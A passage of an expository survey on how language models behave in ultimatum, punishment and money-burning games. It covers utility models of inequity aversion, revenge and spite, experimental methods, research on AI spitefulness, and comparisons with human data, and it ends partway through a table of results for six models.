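# Language Model Behavior in Ultimatum, Punishment and Money-Burning Games

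## The games and how a language model plays them

Economists use small games, usually with real money at stake, to find out when people will give up some of their own payoff to lower someone else's. In the best known, the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Since 2022 researchers have put the same choice to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) gave a model a short scenario in which Mr. Wagner has $10 to divide and offers Ms. Huang $4. The scenario states what each of them gets if she accepts and if she rejects, then stops partway through a sentence about her decision. The model supplies the next word, "accept" or "reject".

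Researchers use that one word for different purposes. Aher and colleagues wanted models to stand in for human subjects. If a model accepts and rejects roughly the same offers as people, an experimenter could try out a design on the model before recruiting anyone. Horton made a similar proposal in 2023. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points out that this proposal raises the question of what a model's behavior in a game is evidence of.

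Other researchers are interested in the model itself, because people have begun to let models make decisions for them. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) test models as possible delegates in bargaining. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines how appropriate people think it is for a model to refuse an offer on a human's behalf.

The games can also reveal a readiness to punish or to do harm for its own sake, and economists designed some of them to look for this in people. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments that remove profit, grievance and inequality as motives, leaving little except a taste for harm to explain why one player would destroy another's money. Researchers can have a language model play by the same rules.

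### Dividing a sum

The benchmark for each game is what a player would choose if it cared only about its own money. People often choose differently, and some other motive or a mistake must then be part of the explanation.

The dictator game is the simplest case. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) gives models a version in which the player starts with 100 points and a partner starts with none. The player decides how many points to give the partner, who has no say. Giving points only reduces the player's own total, so a self-interested player gives none. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that economists therefore commonly treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism.

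In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze first ran as an experiment in 1982, the proposer offers a split and the responder can reject it, in which case both get nothing. Game theorists find the self-interested play by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. Suppose the players are splitting $10 in whole dollars. The responder, who moves last, accepts any offer of $1 or more because the alternative is nothing, and is indifferent only to an offer of zero. The proposer expects this, so it offers $1 and keeps $9, or offers nothing if it thinks an indifferent responder will accept. In the general form that Araujo and Uhlig use, the proposer divides a total U into P1 for itself and P2 for the responder. Backward induction then gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which P1 is close to U and P2 is close to zero.

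A responder might try to get a larger offer by threatening to refuse anything under $4. The threat would work if the proposer believed it. Under backward induction, the proposer doesn't believe it, because a responder who has been offered $1 would lose that dollar by refusing and gain nothing.

### Paying to punish

In the ultimatum game, the responder can punish the proposer only by rejecting the whole deal. Other games let a player pay to fine another player as a separate decision.

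In second-party punishment, the wronged player can pay to punish the player who wronged them. Li and Shirado give two players 100 points each. Each can send 50 points to the other, and the experimenters double any points sent. In the prompt, the model has sent 50 points and its partner has sent nothing, so the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can now pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, for a final 44 against 170, or do nothing. A self-interested player would do nothing, since the 6 points bring no return, but such a player would not have sent the 50 points either. The researchers made that earlier choice for the model by writing it into the prompt.

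In third-party punishment games, an observer decides whether to punish. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, studied observers who must pay to punish a violation that doesn't affect their own payoff. In Li and Shirado's version, three players start with 100 points each. Participant B takes points from Participant C, so C loses 50 and B gains 30. The model, as the third player, can spend 6 of its own points to cut B from 130 back to 100. If it were purely self-interested, it would again keep its points.

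In the public goods game, each member of a group is tempted to let the others contribute. In CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a set of classroom instructions, each of four players has 20 tokens and can put any number into a shared project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member, whoever contributed it. If the other three contribute 45 tokens in total, a player who adds 15 keeps 5 and receives 0.4 × 60 = 24, for a total of 29. A player who adds nothing keeps 20 and receives 0.4 × 45 = 18, for a total of 38. Whatever the others do, a player gets back only 0.4 of each token contributed, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. Four such players end with 20 tokens each, instead of the 32 each would have if all of them contributed everything.

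Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players give up some of their own earnings to punish one another, with no material benefit in return. In another set of instructions, *Public Goods with punishment*, five players start with 20 points each, and each point contributed returns half a point to every player. If three players contribute 10 points each and two contribute nothing, the contributors finish with 25 points and the free riders with 35. A contributor can then spend 5 points to take 10 from a free rider, leaving the contributor with 20 and the free rider with 25.

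Backward induction starts at the punishment stage. Players have already contributed by then, so a self-interested player never pays to fine anyone. Players who expect no fines contribute nothing, as before. If the group plays a known number of rounds, the same argument applies to the last round and then to each earlier round in turn.

Free riders can also pay to fine other players. Economists call it antisocial punishment when a player pays to punish someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did.

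### Destroying money

In the last two games, nobody has broken a rule or withheld a contribution. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) devised the money-burning game in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* Some players first receive gains they have done nothing to deserve. Four people bet over ten rounds. The first two in alphabetical order of surname get 130 units of an experimental currency to bet with in each round, and the other two get 100. The first two also receive a gift of 500 units each, and all four players know about the gifts. Before counting any wins or losses from betting, each of the first two gets 1,800 units in total, and each of the others gets 1,000.

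Each player can then pay to destroy other players' money. The experimenters set the price at 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units per unit destroyed. At a price of 0.1, destroying 800 units of a favored player's money costs 80 units. The player who pays receives none of the destroyed money, so a self-interested player burns nothing at any of these prices.

The joy-of-destruction game has no undeserved gifts. In the original game, from Abbink and Sadrieh's *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), two players earn money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. Each player randomly gets one, two or three questionnaires per round, so their expected earnings are equal. Both then simultaneously choose how much of the other's money to destroy, from nothing to 80 cents in steps of 10 cents. In the open version, the victim sees exactly how much the partner destroyed. In the hidden version,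 a random draw also destroys up to €1.60, and the victim sees only the total loss.

Destruction is free in this original version, which weakens the benchmark because a player who cares only about its own money has no reason to destroy and, in a single round, no reason to hold back. In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) predict that a payoff-maximizing player would not burn in either game. Strictly, that follows only where burning costs the player money. Later experimenters added such a cost. Jeon and Mago describe a single-round version in which the destroyer pays a fifth of the damage.

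### Turning a model into a player

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training on a very large body of writing produces a base model, which only continues documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the preferred kind more likely. A reasoning model is further trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

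Li and Shirado compare pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, one with this reasoning and one without, such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. For most pairs, they had to assume that the two models share training data and methods. The comparison is better controlled for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because a user can switch its extended reasoning on and off.

The prompt replaces the instructions, computer screen and room of participants in a human experiment, and it determines whose choice the model is making. Aher and colleagues have the model complete a story about Ms. Huang. Li and Shirado address it directly as a participant in a study. Araujo and Uhlig use two framings: the model either plays for itself or advises a user on how to play. All of these prompts produce an acceptance or a number on the same scale, but predicting what Ms. Huang will do, making a move and advising a user are different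 tasks. The story form also suits base models, which continue text but aren't trained to answer questions.

Many researchers add a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with given traits. These prompts can contain very little detail. Aher and colleagues vary only names, combining "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames from US census data to get 1,000 simulated people. Zhang and colleagues change a single word to make the player either generous or selfish, and keep a neutral prompt for comparison. Araujo and Uhlig leave personas out because they want to study the model's default behavior.

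The researcher must also decide what form the answer takes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses direct choices: the model replies ACCEPT or REJECT, in one word, to every offer below half the pot. With a pot of $10 in whole dollars, the model answers separate questions at $1, $2, $3 and $4. Li and Shirado instead ask for the minimum acceptable offer, the smallest amount the responder would take, from 0 to 100 points. This threshold gives a response to every possible offer, but it cannot show whether a model would accept $2 but reject $3. The model may also take the question as a chance to bargain, since even a purely self-interested responder would name a high threshold if the proposer saw it before making an offer. The benchmark of almost zero applies only when the threshold stays private.

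A single answer is weak evidence of how a model plays, because the program picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.8 and "reject" 0.2. At temperature 0.5, those become about 0.94 and 0.06, and near zero the model accepts almost every time.

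Li and Shirado run each game 100 times per model at the providers' default settings, except for limits on the length of Claude's output. For one-shot games, researchers start each trial in a fresh context so the model can't see its earlier answers. For repeated games, they add the previous round's choices and earnings to the prompt. A hundred trials with one prompt are draws from a single distribution, so their spread measures how consistent the model's answers are, not differences between people.

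Researchers with access to the model's probabilities do not need to run the same prompt repeatedly. Aher and colleagues divide the probability of "accept" by the combined probability of "accept" and "reject". If those were 0.60 and 0.36, the acceptance rate would be 0.60 / 0.96, or 62.5 percent. The 0.96 is the validity rate, the share of the model's probability that falls on a usable answer. Aher and colleagues adjusted their prompts until the validity rate was close to one before looking at which offers the model accepted, so that they could not tune the prompts toward a result they hoped for.

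The stakes are almost always imaginary. The responder prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes 100 tokens that "have real monetary value", and Araujo and Uhlig raise the pie from $10 to $10,000 by changing a number in the prompt. Economists are stricter with human subjects. Karakostas and colleagues excluded hypothetical, unpaid decisions from their analysis of human experiments, and the same rule would exclude nearly every trial with a model.

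### One trial from prompt to datum

In Araujo and Uhlig's responder test, a program opens a new instance of the model with an empty context and sends it a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole exchange. The prompt requires a single reply in JSON, a plain-text format for data, with two fields: a rationale and a threshold between 0 and 1.

In the game that follows, someone will propose how to divide $10 between themselves and the model. Both receive their shares only if the model accepts; otherwise, neither gets anything. The model is asked for the lowest share it would accept and why.

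The template puts the rationale before the threshold, so a sentence the model writes about fairness, for example, helps determine the number that follows. Even a model with no reasoning training therefore does a little reasoning aloud. The format can also lead to invalid or ambiguous replies, because the threshold is a fraction of the pie, such as 0.3. A reply of 3, meaning three dollars, falls outside the permitted range, and a reply of 1 could mean one dollar or the entire pie.

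Araujo and Uhlig discard replies that are incomplete or inconsistent. They limit most models to 200 tokens but allow 2,000 for a DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes at length before it answers. Li and Shirado accept free text and use GPT-4o to identify the choice when a reply contains more than the option itself, so their measurements also depend on how GPT-4o interprets those replies.

The reply of 0.3 is valid, so the program records it as a minimum acceptable offer of 30 percent, or $3, along with the model's name, the size of the pie, and the fact that the proposer is human and the responder is an AI. The program then clears the context and asks again until it has fifty repetitions for that combination.

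## Telling fairness, revenge and spite apart

A responder whose minimum acceptable offer is 30 percent will give up almost $3 of a $10 pie to leave the proposer with nothing. Self-interest can't explain that, but the responder may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, want to get back at the proposer for a stingy offer, or simply prefer that the proposer have less money. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, argue that refusals alone aren't enough to identify the motive. Writing the motives as formulas shows why, and which other games would help distinguish them.

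### Two players who refuse the same offers

A utility function is a formula that ranks outcomes by how much a player prefers them. The standard one for fairness dates from 1999, when the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave a formula for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. For two players, where x is the player's own payoff and y is the other's, it is:

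U = x − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

A player is behind by y − x if the other player has more, and ahead by x − y if the player has more. Each amount is zero otherwise. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β, the weight on being ahead, is at least zero, less than 1 and no larger than α, the weight on being behind, so being behind bothers a player at least as much as being ahead. They put no upper limit on α. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player.

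The minimum acceptable offer follows in a few steps. Let the pie be 1 and the offer s, with s below one half. A responder who accepts gets s while the proposer gets 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s and has utility s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing gives both players zero, and a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to:

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 20 percent when α is 1/3 and 30 percent when α is 0.75, and it stays below 50 percent however large α is. An inequity-averse responder never refuses half or more, because that would mean giving up the larger share just to remove their own advantage over the proposer.

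For spite, the simplest formula puts a negative weight on the other player's money:

U = x − σy, with σ above zero

Accepting now gives s − σ(1 − s), and refusing again gives zero. The responder accepts if:

s ≥ σ / (1 + σ)

*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) uses a linear formula of this kind, with a weight that varies between people and can be altruistic or spiteful. In Levine's version, the weight also depends on how altruistic or spiteful the player thinks the opponent is.

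An inequity-averse player with α = 0.5 and a spiteful player with σ = 1/3 have the same threshold of 25 percent, since 0.5/2 and (1/3)/(4/3) both equal 0.25. Both refuse $2 out of $10, because accepting would give the inequity-averse player a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and the spiteful player 2 − 8/3, or about −0.67. Both accept $3, which gives them utilities of 1 and about 0.67.

More ultimatum offers wouldn't separate the spiteful player from the inequity-averse one. Multiplying the spiteful player's utility by 1.5 changes none of that player's choices and gives 1.5x − 0.5y, or x − 0.5(y − x), which is the inequity-averse player's utility when behind. The two players will agree on every choice that leaves them behind or level, at any stakes. A responder considering an offer below half always faces such a choice. An experimenter has to make the player level with the other or ahead to separate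 the two types.

In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, this spiteful player has the same α of 0.5 but a β of −0.5, and so enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out because such players have almost no effect on the equilibrium in the games they analyze.

### Letting both players burn money

Suppose each player can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money, the same rate at which Li and Shirado sell punishment. For a player who is at least 4 behind, each purchase narrows the gap by 4. The inequity-averse player loses 1 in money and gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 from the smaller gap. The spiteful player loses 1 and gains 5/3. Both burn. (At smaller gaps the purchase would put the burner ahead. The inequity-averse player still buys if far enough behind, with a cutoff somewhere between 2 and 3 depending on β.)

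The two players differ when endowments are equal. If the inequity-averse player pays 1 to end up 4 ahead, that player's utility changes by −1 − 4β, which is a loss even if β is zero. The spiteful player still gains 2/3, because that player's formula doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

The amount burned can also distinguish inequity aversion from spite. Suppose two players hold 1,000 and 1,800 units, like the disadvantaged and favored players in Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning game. At the same price, an inequity-averse poorer player pays 200 to destroy 1,000 of the other's units and stops there, because both then have 800. A spiteful one pays 360 to destroy all 1,800 and finishes with 640 against zero. An experiment that recorded only whether the player burned would not distinguish the two.

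Jeon and Mago make a similar distinction. They say economists usually interpret burning after an undeserved gift as a response to inequality, but look for another explanation in the joy-of-destruction game. In Abbink and Sadrieh's original version of that game, only expected earnings were equal, so some players ended up behind, but they did not destroy more than the others.

Researchers can also have the same person play a dictator game. Brañas-Garza and colleagues did this with 754 adults from one city and 623 university students, with €20 to divide. Among those who refused every unequal ultimatum offer, 70 percent of the adults and 72 percent of the students gave away half as dictators, while 17 percent of the adults and 15 percent of the students gave nothing. A selfish person would also give nothing but would accept any positive offer, so the researchers treat refusing offers and giving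 nothing, when found together, as an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite.

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who gives nothing as dictator and refuses low offers need not be spiteful. For a dictator who is ahead, each dollar given away closes the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β. If β is below 0.5, that is less than the dollar given up, so the dictator keeps everything. A player with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 therefore gives nothing and refuses offers below 25 percent, yet would never pay to destroy an equal's money. This player minds inequality mainly when it is behind, and has no taste for harm. The dictator game is more useful for ruling out spite, since a player with the simple spiteful utility would never give half away.

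### A wrong to avenge

Revenge is directed only at someone who has done wrong. In the formula for spite, the weight σ would therefore be zero for everyone else. A low offer in the ultimatum game can count as wrongdoing, so a vengeful responder refuses it too.

Experimenters can separate revenge from inequity aversion by removing the proposer's responsibility for the offer. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, a random device set the offer in one condition, and the responders knew it. Some still refused unequal offers, which revenge can't explain. But minimum acceptable offers were significantly higher when the proposer had chosen the split. Fehr and Schmidt accept that in ordinary games, where offers are deliberate, their α may reflect both motives, because a person who punishes bad intentions behaves much like a person who dislikes being behind.

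The opposite approach keeps the wrong and removes the other motives. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) had groups of three students choose whether to cooperate or defect, with defection always paying the individual more. Each student could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. In one treatment, each token spent on punishment removed one token from its target. This leaves the gap between the two players unchanged, so an inequity-averse player has no reason to punish. A spiteful player whose σ is below 1 has no reason to either. Even so, 28 of 47 cooperators punished defectors, while only one of 46 defectors punished anybody.

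In another treatment, a token removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. The share of cooperators who punished defectors was 68.5 percent, not much higher than before, but now 34 percent of defectors punished cooperators and 40.4 percent punished other defectors. A defector has no obvious reason to take revenge on someone who cooperated. Falk and colleagues conclude that cooperators mostly wanted to retaliate, and that defectors punished to widen the gap between themselves and their targets. But the defectors' behavior doesn't show that they cared about the gap, because a player who puts a modest negative weight on other people's money would also punish at these rates and stop when a token removes only one.

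In third-party punishment, nobody has wronged the observer, but the observer may still have a personal motive to punish if the payoffs leave them behind the taker. In Li and Shirado's version, the observer can pay 6 of their 100 points to cut the taker from 130 to 100. With more than two players, Fehr and Schmidt's model averages the gaps over all the other players. If α = 0.5, narrowing the gap to the taker from 30 points to 6 is worth 0.5 × 24/2 = 6 points, exactly the cost. Paying also shrinks the observer's lead over the victim, so any β above zero makes it the better choice. An observer could therefore pay without thinking that the taker had done anything wrong. Starting the observer at 130 points would remove that explanation.

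*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* combines the ultimatum game with third-party punishment. Of 453 participants, 263 refused at least one unfair offer, and 144 of those also paid to punish as third parties. These 144 scored well above average on a measure of prosocial behavior. The study classes the other 119, who refused an offer but did not pay to punish as third parties, as spiteful punishers. But a person who avenges only injuries to themselves would make the same choices, so some of the 119 may have been vengeful without being spiteful toward people in general.

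### Fear of being struck first

A player may also destroy the other's money because they expect the other to destroy theirs. In Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game, which Jeon and Mago describe, a player who strikes destroys the other's earnings and leaves them unable to strike back, so striking can be self-protection even though it costs money. In the usual joy-of-destruction game, both players choose at the same time, so destroying the other's money doesn't protect one's own. A player who destroys out of fear is then taking revenge in advance for something the partner may not have done.

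One-sided designs give only one player the power to destroy the other's money, so that player has no attack to fear or repay. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago review, about half the players destroyed money when both could, compared with 4 percent when only one could.

Jeon and Mago combine the motives in a single utility function. Its terms cover the player's own money, the comparison with the other player's payoff, pleasure in the destructive act itself, pleasure that grows with the damage done, and the response to the other player's actual or expected destruction. The simple formula with σ includes only the pleasure that grows with damage. In a one-sided game played once with equal endowments, there is no attack to respond to, and both money and inequity aversion count against paying to destroy. A player who pays must therefore be getting some pleasure from the act or the damage.

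That argument works by elimination, so it depends on the list of motives being complete. Jeon and Mago report that destruction dropped considerably when experimenters gave people something else to do, which suggests that some of them had been bored. Jeon and Mago also discuss a wish to influence what happens to others, for better or worse, which would explain why some people who destroy money are generous in other games. A player who misunderstood the rules could also destroy money without any motive.

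### When refusal cannot hurt the proposer

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their share. Refusing an offer of s costs a spiteful responder s and takes nothing from the proposer. An inequity-averse responder loses s and falls further behind by s, for a total loss of s(1 + α). Neither should ever refuse. A vengeful responder has no reason to refuse either, since refusing doesn't hurt the proposer.

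Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, had people play both the ultimatum game and the impunity game. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep 80 percent, and didn't know which game they were in, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game.

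An earlier paper, *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found much more refusal, with rates of 30 to 40 percent in the impunity game and 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal, so sending a message couldn't have been the reason. This suggests that some people refuse out of an emotional commitment that doesn't depend on the consequences. Buskens and colleagues object that the earlier experiments used preset offers or showed responders only unfair ones, and that people who doubt a real proposer is involved may behave differently. Their own design avoids that problem, which makes their lower figure more convincing. In both sets of experiments, refusals became less common but didn't disappear when refusing didn't hurt the proposer.

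Research on language models has already used this variant, but called it the ultimatum game. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wanted everyday stories with the structure of the game. They found it extremely difficult to think of convincing reasons why a refusal would also wipe out the proposer's payoff, so they let the proposer keep it. They interpret a refusal in these stories as a sign of injured reputation. Such a refusal can't be evidence that a model is willing to give something up to hurt a proposer.

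### Valuing harm and punishing to deter

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce the risk of extreme suffering from advanced AI, has tried to define these motives for AI systems. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by researchers at the center, calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Spite can be a general wish to frustrate others, hostility toward members of a particular group, or vengefulness, which is aimed at agents who seem to have wronged the spiteful agent or broken a norm. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, also written for the center, defines vengefulness more narrowly, as spite toward agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it. Under that definition, an observer who punishes a theft from a stranger isn't being vengeful.

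The word "intrinsically" matters because the formulas overlap. An inequity-averse player who is behind puts a negative weight on the other's money, and "under some conditions" could be read to include that. But this player harms the other to close a gap and has no use for harm once the gap is gone. Under Falk and colleagues' stricter definition, a spiteful person dislikes the other's payoff however fairly the other behaved and however the money was divided, so vengefulness would not count as spite.

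Punishment can also be meant to deter. An agent that fines a free rider so that the free rider will contribute next time doesn't need to value the harm, and would be just as happy if a warning worked. In a repeated public goods game, a fine can earn the punisher more than it costs by raising later contributions. The punisher can't gain this way in the last round, in a single round between strangers, or when the victim can't tell that anyone has punished them, as in the hidden version of the joy-of-destruction game. A player who pays to harm a wrongdoer under those conditions looks vengeful, but may also be following a habit that makes sense elsewhere. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cites a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people don't seem to be thinking about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge.

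The size of a punishment can also help identify its motive. Taylor uses "punitiveness" for a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments, and wants researchers to distinguish it from deterrence and the enforcement of norms. Chan and colleagues designed a choice in which a model picks a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment for someone who has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification. Deterrence could justify a proportionate punishment, but it doesn't explain harm beyond what is needed to change behavior. Taylor would not call one harsh choice a preference, because she uses that term for a system that acts to bring about the same consequence across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training.

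A "yes" in the table below means that a player with only that motive could make the choice, given suitable payoffs. Each game lasts one round unless otherwise noted.

| Choice | Inequity aversion | Revenge | Spite | Fear or deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a low ultimatum offer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusing a low offer set at random | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Refusing when the proposer keeps their share | No | No | No | No |
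| Giving half as dictator | Yes, if β is at least 0.5 | No | No | No |
| Paying 1 to take 5 from a richer wrongdoer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they will meet again |
| Paying 1 to take 1 from a wrongdoer | No | Yes | Only if σ is above 1 | Only if they will meet again |
| Free rider fining a poorer contributor, repeated rounds | No | Only for an earlier fine | Yes | Yes, to discourage fines |
| Burning the money of a player who got an undeserved gift, when both can burn | Yes | Only in advance | Yes | Yes |
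| Destroying an equal's money, when both can destroy | No | Only in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Destroying an equal's money, when only one can destroy | No | No | Yes | No |

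## Do language models reject unfair offers?

Many language models hardly ever refuse offers, so the question of why they refuse often doesn't arise. GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, accepts almost any offer. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, accepts only offers of nearly half the total or more. Neither model behaves like a typical person, but people also vary a lot, so any claim that a model is "human-like" needs to be checked against data on how people respond.

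### What people accept

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers, all from games with real money. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the money on average, and responders refused 16.2 percent of offers. Average offers varied widely between experiments, with 26 percent among 21 people in Peru and 51 percent in a small Japanese sample.

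The 16.2 percent covers only the offers that proposers chose to make, and proposers who expect a refusal avoid low offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, cites several reviews that found most responders refuse offers of 20 percent or less. However, only a third of responders refused offers of 20 percent in the experiment by Buskens and colleagues.

Responders react much more to the share than to the amount of money. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' regression, enlarging the average pie (about $37) by 48 percent reduces refusals as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. When the offer is 40 percent, the larger pie gives the responder about $7 more, while the extra percentage point adds only 37 cents.

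In the same data, the rejection rate was also about 13 percentage points higher when responders stated a minimum in advance than when they answered yes or no to an actual offer, after controlling for the size of the offer and the pie. Researchers should therefore compare a model's stated threshold with human thresholds, because comparing it with people's yes-or-no answers would make the model look too demanding.

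*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011) used a design that produced many low offers, with much more money at stake than in earlier experiments. People became less likely to reject the same percentage offer as the stakes rose, and rejection rates approached zero. But *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), another meta-analysis, found that stakes had almost no effect on how much proposers offered in ultimatum games (0.02 standard deviations).

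Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing partners. As responders gained experience, they rejected low offers more often and accepted high ones more often. A model that starts each trial with an empty context has no such experience, so it is better compared with people playing for the first time.

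### Predicting another person's answer

Early evidence suggested that language models could reject unfair offers much as people do. Aher and colleagues gave their story about Mr. Wagner and Ms. Huang to five OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, using 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10. The largest model, text-davinci-002, came close to the human results. It almost always predicted that the responder would accept half or more, and rarely predicted that they would accept $0 or $1. The smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate for fair and unfair splits.

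Changing "Mr." and "Ms." in the names had a large effect on text-davinci-002. Its average acceptance rate for a $2 offer was 60 percent when a woman made the offer to a man and 20 percent when a man made it to a woman. Aher and colleagues note that some human experiments have also found men more accepting of offers from women, though the human evidence on gender isn't consistent. The model's average acceptance curve therefore depends heavily on the mix of names. The researchers used equal numbers of each combination, so their average matches the human one for that mix.

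Pairs of names with a high acceptance rate at $1 tended to have high rates at $2, $3 and $4 as well, with correlations above 0.9. The names therefore had a consistent effect on the model's answers rather than just adding noise, which the researchers take as support for using names to simulate different people.

These results don't show that text-davinci-002 would itself reject a $2 offer. A model trained on a lot of text about people can predict Ms. Huang's answer even if it has no objection to unfair splits.

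Chan and colleagues gave models scenarios in which someone has received a stingy offer, and asked whether that person should accept. Among the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger ones recommended refusing more often. The ordinary GPT-3 models and UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, showed no clear trend with size.

These scenarios follow the impunity game, where a refusal doesn't hurt the proposer and people refuse much less often than in the ultimatum game. By refusing more often, the larger models were moving toward a choice that is less common among people, so the trend only resembles the shift toward human behavior that Aher and colleagues found.

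A refusal could still make sense as a way to build a reputation, but only if the two parties will meet again. Chan and colleagues described the interaction as either a single encounter or one that would repeat indefinitely, and found no significant difference between the two in any model. The scenarios were also uneven. When the researchers checked a sample of the machine-written ones, they disagreed with the hired reviewers on 28 percent of the dictator and ultimatum stories.

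### Asking the model for its own minimum

Later experiments ask the model to play. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B play games with $100 at stake. They asked each model for the lowest offer it would accept until they had 100 valid answers. The human answers for comparison came from a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, which compared OpenAI's chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with people in the same set of games.

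GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen set lower minimum acceptable offers than people did, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. GPT-4o set its minimum at $1 all 100 times.

As a dictator, GPT-4o also made the same choice every time, giving away $50. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this is inconsistent with accepting $1. Giving half requires a β of at least 0.5, and they assume α is at least as large as β, so a player who gives away $50 should turn down $24. Accepting $1 requires an α of about 0.01 or less. GPT-4o plays as if it minds having more than the other player and hardly minds having less, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

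Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that GPT-4o passes a "Turing test" in every game, including as responder. The test, which Mei and colleagues also used, repeatedly draws one answer from the model and one from the human data. A model passes if, in more than half of the draws, its answer is at least as common among people as the human answer.

A model can pass this test without behaving like a population of people, because the test favors common answers and doesn't measure whether the model's answers are spread out the way people's are. Suppose that 30 percent of people name $50 as their minimum, 15 percent name $1, and the rest name other amounts, each chosen by at most 5 percent. A model that always says $1 loses only when the human answer drawn for comparison is $50, because only $50 is more common. It ties or wins the other 70 percent of the time, so it passes easily, although 85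 percent of people gave a different answer.

People's answers varied much more than those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues calculated a standard deviation across all the games, scaled to the range of possible answers. It was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama came close to people at 0.218, but it failed the Turing test in two games and did worse on the test than the other two models.

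Replacing the open question with a list of 21 options also changed the answers significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons across the games. In the ultimatum game, the options were $5 apart, so GPT-4o could no longer give its usual answer of $1.

### Six models at four stakes

Araujo and Uhlig compared the widest range of stakes and opponents. They tested six models with pies of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, against human and AI proposers. The models both played for themselves and advised a user. All except GPT-5 mini were small enough to run on a consumer notebook.

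The table gives the average minimum acceptable share for each model. The stakes column shows the endpoints of a straight line fitted to each model's answers, with each tenfold increase in the pie counting as one step. The last two columns show the average change in percentage points when the proposer is human instead of an AI, and when the model advises a user instead of playing for itself.

| Model | Average minimum | From $10 to $10,000 | Human proposer | Advising a user |
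|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.2% to 0.2% | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.9% to 14.1% | −14.9 | −9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 20.4% to 3.1% | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.5% | 23.7% to 3.8% | +6.5 | −11.4 |
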